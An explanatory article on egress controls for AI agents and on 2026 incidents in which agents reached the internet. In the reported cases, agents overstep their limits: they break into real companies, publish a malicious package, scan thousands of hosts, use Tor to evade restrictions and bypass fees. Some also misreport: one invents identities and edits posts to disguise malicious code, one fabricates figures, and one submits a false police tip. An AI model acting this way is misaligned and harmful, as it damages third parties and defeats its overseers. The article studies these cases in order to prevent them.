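# Network egress controls for AI agents: default-deny routing and the risk of unauthorised scanning from an operator's address

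## What are egress controls, and whose address does an agent's traffic carry?

Egress is the network traffic that leaves a computer environment, and egress controls are the rules, and the equipment enforcing them, that decide which outbound connections to allow. Firewalls are better known for blocking unwanted incoming connections, but AI agents have made outbound controls more important. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, so that the model's text becomes actions on a computer. If nothing limits its outbound connections, an agent can probe or break into machines without their owners' consent. Those owners will see the traffic coming from the network of the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls the machine and network it acts from.

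### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it over the internet to a server that runs the model. The server returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its arguments, for example a shell command and the folder to run it in. The program runs the command on the user's computer, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn can involve hundreds of calls.

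The model runs on a remote server and produces text, while its commands run on the operator's machine, so any connection a command opens starts there. A single tool call, such as a shell command, can start a program that opens thousands of connections before the model produces another word. A sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user attaches from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

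### Addresses, ports and names

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the IP addresses of its source and destination. An IP address is a number, such as 203.0.113.10, that identifies a machine, or at least a point on a network. A port number identifies one service on that machine. By convention, port 22 is for remote login, 25 for mail, 80 for ordinary web pages and 443 for encrypted ones. In TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, port numbers are 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. The side that opens a connection also needs a port. Srisuresh and Holdrege (1999) note in *NAT Terminology and Considerations* that clients typically pick one from 1024 upwards, while servers mostly listen on lower ports.

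A TCP connection begins with a three-message handshake, specified in Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*. The client sends a packet marked SYN (for "synchronise"). If a server is listening on the target port, it replies with its own SYN and an acknowledgement, the client acknowledges the reply, and data can flow. If nothing is listening, the machine sends a reset. A firewall may also discard the packet, in which case the client receives no reply and eventually times out. Each outcome gives the client information before it has sent any content. The handshake also makes the source address fairly trustworthy, because a client that forged its address would not normally receive the server's reply and so could not finish the handshake.

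People and programs mostly refer to servers by name. Before a command can contact example.org, the machine has to look up that name's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which is itself an outbound query. If the site uses encryption, the client then starts a second handshake inside the TCP connection, using a protocol called TLS. The first message of this handshake usually contains the server's name in readable form, because one address may host many sites and the server needs the name to select the right one.

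This readable name is useful for filtering traffic by destination, but it is starting to disappear. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way for the client to encrypt the name under a key that the server publishes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the specification in March 2026 (IETF, 2026). Rescorla and colleagues note that the method does not hide the destination by itself, because a plain-text DNS lookup or the server's IP address can still reveal it. But DNS lookups can be encrypted too, and an IP address shared by many sites reveals little about which one the client is contacting.

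### One connection, from the container to a stranger's log

Suppose the agent's shell runs in a container, an isolated environment that shares a host machine's operating system but has its own files and network address. That address is private and works only inside the host, so replies from the internet could not reach it. Address translation solves this problem. The IETF's *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* describes the common form, in which a device maps many private addresses and their ports to a single outside address and its ports. The device records each mapping so that it can send replies to the right private address and port.

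Docker, the most widely known container software, does this by default. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls it masquerading: packets that leave the host get the address of the host's own network interface as their source. Docker's network notes, in a copy that Debian distributes, trace the route from a container at 172.17.0.2 across a virtual bridge to the host's network card. In an office the host itself often has a private address, and the office gateway then translates a second time. With invented addresses for everything beyond the container, a connection to a stranger's web server would look like this:

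| Where the packet is | Source address and port | Destination address and port |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the container | 172.17.0.2, port 51514 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Leaving the host | 10.0.0.5, port 51514 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| Leaving the operator's network | 203.0.113.10, port 40022 | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |

Only the last row is visible to the stranger's server. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) advises recording the source address, the source port and the time to the second, plus the protocol and destination port if the server offers several services. The log entry is then, in effect, "203.0.113.10, port 40022, 14:03:07 UTC, TCP, port 443". None of these fields shows whether a model was involved. A web server often also stores a label naming the client software, but a command-line download tool puts its own name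 there, and whoever writes the command can change it. An employee who typed the same command by hand would leave the same entry.

The port and the time are there because of address translation. Internet providers ran short of addresses and now often put many customers behind one. Durand and colleagues warn that the outside address alone then no longer identifies a customer. The provider also needs the source port and an accurate time to look up who was using the address. The same problem arises on a smaller scale within an operator's own network, where an operator with forty containers behind one gateway will need its own records to tell which container made the connection.

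The stranger can find the network's owner in a minute or so. Regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses and keep public records of who holds them. ARIN's *Using Whois* explains that anyone can type an address into the North American registry's search page and get the block it belongs to, the organisation responsible, and the points of contact. The record also shows whether an internet provider holds the block or has passed it on to a customer. A sample entry in ARIN's *Whois/Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP)* covers 1,024 addresses and gives the registrant's name and postal address, along with the email address and telephone number of a contact whose roles include handling abuse reports. If the operator has its own block, the record names the operator. If it rents a server, the record will more likely name the cloud provider, which knows which customer had the address and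 will pass the complaint on.

Deliberate attackers try to keep their traffic from carrying their own address. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker whose agent probed the AI search company Perplexity through about 290 proxy addresses, so blocking any one of them achieved little. Ordinary operators don't have such proxies in front of their agents and have no legitimate reason to buy them.

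### What a port scan is, and how long one takes

A port scan is a series of connection attempts to many ports or many hosts to learn which services answer. A horizontal scan tries the same port on many machines, and a vertical scan tries many ports on one machine. Google Cloud uses these two categories in a detector for AI agents that scan from its platform, and rates a detection as low severity by default. The rating is defensible because scanning has legitimate uses. Kaspersky's *Port scanning* notes that security staff scan networks to find weak machines, and that criminals do it to prepare an attack.

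Scanning and exploiting a flaw involve different techniques and, in many legal systems, may have different consequences. A scan establishes, for example, that a service is listening on port 443 at a certain address. Exploitation makes that service do something its owner did not allow, such as run a command or release the contents of a database. In practice, scanning tends to lead to exploitation. For example, in one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and then broke into one company's application.

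The time a scan takes is easy to work out:

time = (hosts × ports per host) ÷ attempts per second

At 100 attempts a second, trying one port on each of 9,000 hosts takes 9,000 ÷ 100 = 90 seconds. At that rate, trying all 65,536 ports on a single host would take about 11 minutes, and trying a thousand ports on each of the 9,000 hosts would take 25 hours. The rate depends on running attempts in parallel. A program that tried one host at a time, and waited a second for each one that didn't reply, could need two and a half hours for the same 9,000.

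The rate of 100 a second is illustrative but realistic. The agent that probed Perplexity sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second. Help Net Security also gives a figure of more than 200 a second, which must be a momentary peak. Those were web requests to one company, which take more work than bare connection attempts. At such speeds, a person reading the agent's transcript as it appears might see one command go out, and the scan would be over by the time its output came back.

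### Operator, developer, provider, evaluator, user

Several parties may be involved in a connection recorded in the stranger's log, and their duties and means of preventing it differ. The operator controls the machine and the network, so it can set egress rules. The model developer trains the model and usually runs the server that produces its text, but may be unable to see the operator's network. A cloud provider rents out the machine and often the address. An outside evaluator is a firm that tests a model for its developer, often in an environment the evaluator built. The user gives the agent its task.

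One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. A programmer who runs Codex on a laptop is both user and operator. OpenAI also offers a hosted arrangement in which its own service runs the model's shell commands in containers. OpenAI is then both the model's developer and the supplier of the environment, and the traffic starts from infrastructure that the user does not control. Evaluations can make the roles harder to separate. In the incidents that Anthropic reported, the models reached the internet from, or while working with, the test environment of an outside evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Each company had misunderstood what the other had set up, and neither knew that the route was open. It is hard to identify a single operator in such a case, and the registration record would help little, because it shows who holds an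 address and not who was supposed to close the connection.

### Default-allow and default-deny

A default-allow network permits connections that no rule mentions, while a default-deny network refuses them and permits only connections to destinations on an allowlist, the list of explicit exceptions. Under Docker's standard settings, outsiders cannot reach a container's port unless someone publishes it, but the container can connect freely to the outside world, as docker-k8s-lab's *Container Port Mapping in Bridge networking* describes. An operator who runs an agent in an ordinary container with these settings is therefore using default-allow egress, perhaps without noticing.

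The table compares the two for an agent whose task requires one thing from outside, a server that supplies software packages.

| | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, in order | 1. Permit everything | 1. Permit packages.example.org, port 443<br>2. Refuse everything else |
| Agent downloads a package | Permitted | Permitted by rule 1 |
| Agent opens a stranger's website | Permitted | Refused by rule 2 |
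| Agent tries port 22 on 9,000 hosts | Permitted 9,000 times | Refused 9,000 times |

An operator can block destinations on a default-allow network, but has to think of each one in advance, and IPv4 alone has about 4.3 billion addresses. With default-deny, the operator lists only the destinations the task needs, which is usually a much shorter job. An omission from that list makes a download fail until somebody adds an entry, whereas an omission from a blocklist lets the agent reach a stranger's machine, and the operator may first learn of it from that machine's owner.

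## What have agents done when they had an open route to the internet?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models and data. Many of the other agents that got into strangers' systems that year already had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes tests in which a configuration mistake gave its models that access from a test in which the evaluator gave it to a model on purpose. Other agents had ordinary web access for tasks unrelated to hacking, and some of them also caused trouble.

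### Tests in environments built by Irregular

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude attacked real organisations and gained access to their systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

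All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation and, wrongly, that Irregular's machines were offline. It did not say which systems were in scope. It also ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, because the tests are meant to measure what a model can do without them. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to a fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September.

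Anthropic considers the first incident the most harmful. Irregular had invented a company as the target, but the company's name matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, found that it could reach the real company, and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

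In the second incident, a different model, Claude Mythos 5, found setup instructions in its fictional environment that told new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No such package existed. Claude wrote a malicious one and published it under that name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. According to Anthropic, the model needed an email address to get a PyPI account and decided it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code copied credentials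 from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Those 15 systems fetched the package themselves, so a record of Claude's outbound connections would not have listed them as targets. It would have shown an upload to a registry that programmers use every day and visits to email and payment services, activity that is much harder to recognise than a scan.

The third incident was the scan of roughly 9,000 targets mentioned earlier. An internal research model began the scan because it could not reach its fictional target, then broke into one company's application with basic, well-known techniques. Late in the run, it worked out that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Stopping was the most reassuring behaviour in the three incidents, but it may have been luck, because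 the model continued the attack in most of the new runs when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the same transcript.

A fourth incident came to light in August. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of these runs, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The run was from January 2026, earlier than any incident in the July report, which dated the first ones to April. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe as these four.

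In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it gave the models' own reasoning and recklessness more of the blame, but it still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, also told that it had no internet access, had exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Meta had also confirmed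 a case and that Irregular declined to say whether any other client was affected.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the most detail on the exercise in which the target's invented name matched a real domain. The task was to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. The instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, so nobody had directed the models to the real domain. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to an existing company or website, but its initial review missed this site, which it describes as not widely known. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular thinks most frontier models could have exploited it easily. In one run, a model went to another site with a somewhat similar name and collected credentials that someone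 had posted publicly. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular never gives the total number of incidents, and collects objections from security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treats several break-ins as one because they shared a cause. He also found three different explanations for the name collision: an oversight by staff, a domain too obscure to notice, and the possibility that somebody registers a matching domain after the exercise has been designed. The difference matters because one of Irregular's proposed remedies, rechecking names continuously, helps mainly with the last of these. The Record also reported that Irregular did not say whether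 the affected third parties had been notified, but this complaint seems mistaken, since Irregular states twice in its post that they were.

Anthropic's reports support Woodward's main objection. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic states that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The planted package and the scan of 9,000 targets had nothing to do with a company's name. All the cases involved an open internet connection, and an account that concentrates on the name leaves out this more general failure. A better name check would have protected one company but not the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package.

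It is also unclear what kind of mistake led to the connection. Irregular says that internet access was available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. A setting may have been wrong, or it may have been normal for Irregular while Anthropic assumed otherwise. In either case, someone could have discovered the access by trying to open an outside connection from the test machines before the first run. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet route among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

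### A test with deliberate access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's, according to its *Incident Report*. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. According to OpenAI, the agents had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

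In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took actions against real people and organisations that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. AISI also gives the number of runs for these two models, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
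|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are imperfect estimates of each model's behaviour because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. In addition, most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

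In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them.

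No technical barrier stopped the agent from reaching the maintainer, who refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

During the test, the agent got round some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by relaying it through other people's machines. GitHub would then have seen the address of a Tor relay instead of AISI's. An agent with unrestricted egress can therefore hide its operator's address even if the operator has not arranged for this. GPT-5.6 Sol also signed up with an outside service and, OpenAI reports, used a public tunnelling service to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the public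 internet. Outbound access was thus enough to open an inbound route. The server held attack code meant for the simulated range. The arrangement did not work as the model intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive justification for granting access.

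### Agents with ordinary tasks

An agent can cause trouble online without anyone asking it to hack. In May 2026, one tried to join and scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run over links between their own machines, mostly to practise the routing methods that internet providers use. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes the incident from the perspective of the people the agent tried to scan. The agent never connected. A newcomer to DN42 needs a link to an existing participant, so members had a chance to object before being scanned, which the owners of ordinary internet servers do not get.

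Lan Tian's account includes a calculation for scanning fd00::/8, a block of private addresses in IPv6, the newer and far larger internet address system. The block fixes the first eight of an IPv6 address's 128 bits, which leaves 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Trying one port on each at 100 attempts a second would take around 4 × 10²⁶ years, so a scan could finish only if it covered a tiny fraction of them.

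The agent spent much of its time in DN42's chat channel, where its arrival caused chaos. The discussion there included an opt-out mechanism, which puts the burden on people who do not want to be scanned, and anyone who misses the announcement gets scanned. The agent also built a website with notes on how individual participants behaved, while participants toyed with it and tried to trap it with software that generates endless worthless text. The operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30 from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Nobody broke into anything, and the only financial loss on record was the operator's.

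Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases that are closer to what an ordinary business might have its agents do. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judges the real-world effect minimal and the conduct much less serious than the summer's break-ins.

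Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in software on the university's server, used it to run its own commands there, and completed the calculation. In two other cases, Mythos 5 obtained data that agencies offered for a fee, using access tokens that the agencies' websites send to every visitor's browser. One of these cases happened during a researcher's everyday use of the model, not in a test. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had placed on their web-fetching tools as a safeguard.

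In one test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Anthropic had clearly told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several forms because it wrongly expected the button to lead to one more confirmation page.

Haiku 4.5 also sent false information to the police. On 18 July it was asked to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, the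 model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The tip went into the site's spam records and never reached investigators. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

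IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six comparable cases that OpenAI published in September. In one, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. The model searched public code repositories for an exposed access key, used it without authorisation, still failed to get the figures, and made them up. Another model correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size, but its instructions called for a citation from a browser. It uploaded its own file to the internet without asking the user, so it could cite the file.

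A week later, a more serious case became public: OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, and that the government heard about the breach almost three months after it happened.

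### The cases by type of route

The table covers the cases in which the way the agent got online is reasonably clear.

| Route | Agent and task | What it did outside its task | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open by mistake | Claude Opus 4.7, capture-the-flag, four runs | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name | Stolen credentials, access to live data, deleted records |
| Open by mistake | Claude Mythos 5, capture-the-flag | Published a malicious package | 15 systems ran it; break-in at a security company |
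| Open by mistake | Anthropic research model, capture-the-flag | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Break-in at one company |
| Open by mistake | Early Claude Opus 4.6, capture-the-flag | Attacked third parties | Break-ins |
| Open by mistake | OpenAI model, capture-the-flag | Attacked a real site with the fictional target's name | Break-in, use of the site's credentials |
| Open by mistake | Meta model, Irregular evaluation | Attacked a real company | Break-in |
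| Open by design, for an attack exercise | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | No harm found |
| Ordinary access | DN42 agent, network scan | Pressed on in the chat channel, never connected | $6,531.30 bill for the operator |
| Ordinary access | Claude models, web tasks | Ran commands on a university server, submitted forms, bypassed fees | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
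| Ordinary access | OpenAI models, research questions | Used an exposed key, uploaded a file | No outside damage reported |

Anthropic's and AISI's figures are not comparable as rates because they count different kinds of run. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are one in 23,501, while AISI's 10 in 122 are about one in 12, a rate nearly two thousand times higher. All of AISI's runs had internet access, but Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and four of the six came from one exercise with an unlucky name. Estimating how often an agent with an open route attacks a stranger would require the number of runs that had both a working connection and a target the agent could not reach, which Anthropic's total does not provide. AISI tested a few models under unusually permissive conditions and warns that it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

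The number of incidents is also a minimum, because most surfaced only when somebody went looking. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months without knowing that a model had written it. OpenAI did not know about the breach in Australia for months, according to the headline of *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026).

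Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, and that its staff knew agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI cautions that its six reports are not evidence of how often such incidents happen.

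Almost all the known cases come from organisations that develop or test models, keep full transcripts and have people who can search them. A small firm that runs a coding agent may have neither full transcripts nor anyone who can search them. The DN42 agent became known because it talked to the people whose network it meant to scan. If an agent quietly scanned strangers from an office network, they would see only the office's address in their logs and would have no reason to report the scan as an AI incident.

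## Why does an agent go after systems outside its task?

Most of the 2026 incidents had more than one cause. An agent that attacks a system outside its task may be doing what someone asked. It may also have been given no explicit limits, be stuck on a task it cannot finish, mistake a real company for part of an exercise, have learned in training that probing is rewarded, or follow instructions that someone else planted for it to find. These causes have different remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

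### Instructions to attack, with no stated limit

The simplest cause is an instruction to scan or attack something. The DN42 agent tried to scan a network because that was its job. Agents in capture-the-flag exercises are also told to break into something, and Anthropic pointed out in July that attacking an external system was in line with the task it had given Claude. Anthropic later ran the hacking filters from its public models over the transcripts of its first three incidents. The filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which were still part of the instructions.

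Agents also bypassed restrictions and used a stranger's access key during ordinary research tasks, so an order to attack cannot be the whole explanation. Even in an attack exercise, the order alone does not determine whom to attack. Anthropic's prompts set no scope. AISI's prompts did, but they had no rule against attacking outsiders over the open internet or deceiving people. AISI explains that such rules had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

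An agent without a clear list of targets may choose systems because they resemble something in its task. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent in AISI's test wrongly connected two people to the exercise. The agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a software project whose name matched a keyword from the simulated network's theme. The project led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own record of DNS lookups. The agent then planned to tamper with software that one of them maintained and wait for a machine in the exercise to install the update, but no machine there was going to install it.

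Matching names led models from both OpenAI and Anthropic to systems outside their tasks. In Anthropic's case, the model was Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic paused its transcript at various points and asked it questions, it described the company as a real, operating business in 89% of its answers and claimed authorisation to access the system in 75%. It usually assumed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise network. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it did not have permission. In re-runs of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission without prompting only 1.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 was in effect treating any system it could reach as permitted, which on a network with open egress includes the whole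 internet.

### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

The best figures on blocked tasks come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. No model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. During the evaluation, agents improvised a message board inside the server that supplied their software packages, and they used it to share requests, credentials and techniques. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198. The difference per task is even larger than these percentages suggest:

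(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear on the board. The 198 are not necessarily all impossible, but ExploitGym states that some of its tasks may be.

OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. It gave some of them far more reasoning time than its products allow, and it had trained the research model behind most of the break-in to be highly persistent. The effects of task difficulty and persistence are hard to separate in these data, because an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps going until its budget runs out if the task is unsolvable. Some of the factor of 47 probably reflects this extra time.

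In two earlier cases, the agents' assigned tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, but no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package server to get the files, and failed. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. These cases are probably more relevant to an ordinary business than the ExploitGym results, since businesses encounter missing files much more often than capture-the-flag exercises.

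Anthropic's incidents also involved agents that were stuck. The research model lost its target when the evaluation environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the correct target before it looked elsewhere. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task as impossible, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's setup. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

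Anthropic then ran replays in which it told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken and it gave a valid reason. In replays that started early, the model always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. This option is easy to provide and seems to work best before the agent has started looking for alternatives.

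An agent may go after systems outside its task even when the task is not blocked. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved although it had the instructions it needed.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure and attributed them mainly to Claude's mistaken belief that real systems were part of the exercise. Claude had been wrongly told that it was offline, and Anthropic said it had reached this belief "arguably reasonably".

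By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, or continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

One experiment behind the change used the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model each tool call's output separately, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. For the research model, during the period when it was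 testing whether the internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

This comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic had asked the fresh copies whether the evidence looked real, while the original was busy with a task and had been told that it was offline. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by these differences. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. The false statement about internet access had been in the prompt from the beginning, so it alone cannot explain the decline.

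The model's answers were also inconsistent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or did less only 7% of the time. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Using tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, Anthropic found weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down, but considers these results inconclusive.

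Anthropic also edited transcripts and re-ran the models from chosen points to see which changes affected their actions:

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Technical signs that the servers were real | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
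| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the site belonged to a years-old business | Engaged with the site in 67% of replays, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model prohibiting access | Never engaged |

Hints that the target was real had little effect on either model's behaviour, even though they made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that it might be real. A clear statement that the target was real worked for Mythos 5, and a clear prohibition worked for Opus 4.7.

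For Mythos 5, the September diagnosis is more convincing than the July one. For the research model, a mistake remains plausible because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and in 75% of replays of that period it concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, so its mistake was about permission. Anthropic was assessing its own models, largely with other models as graders, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

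The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents in AISI's incident attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and the hacking filters were switched off. This is compatible with Anthropic's revised view, because the open connection explains how an agent could reach a system outside its task, while its reasoning and training help explain why it attacked one.

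### The UK replay study

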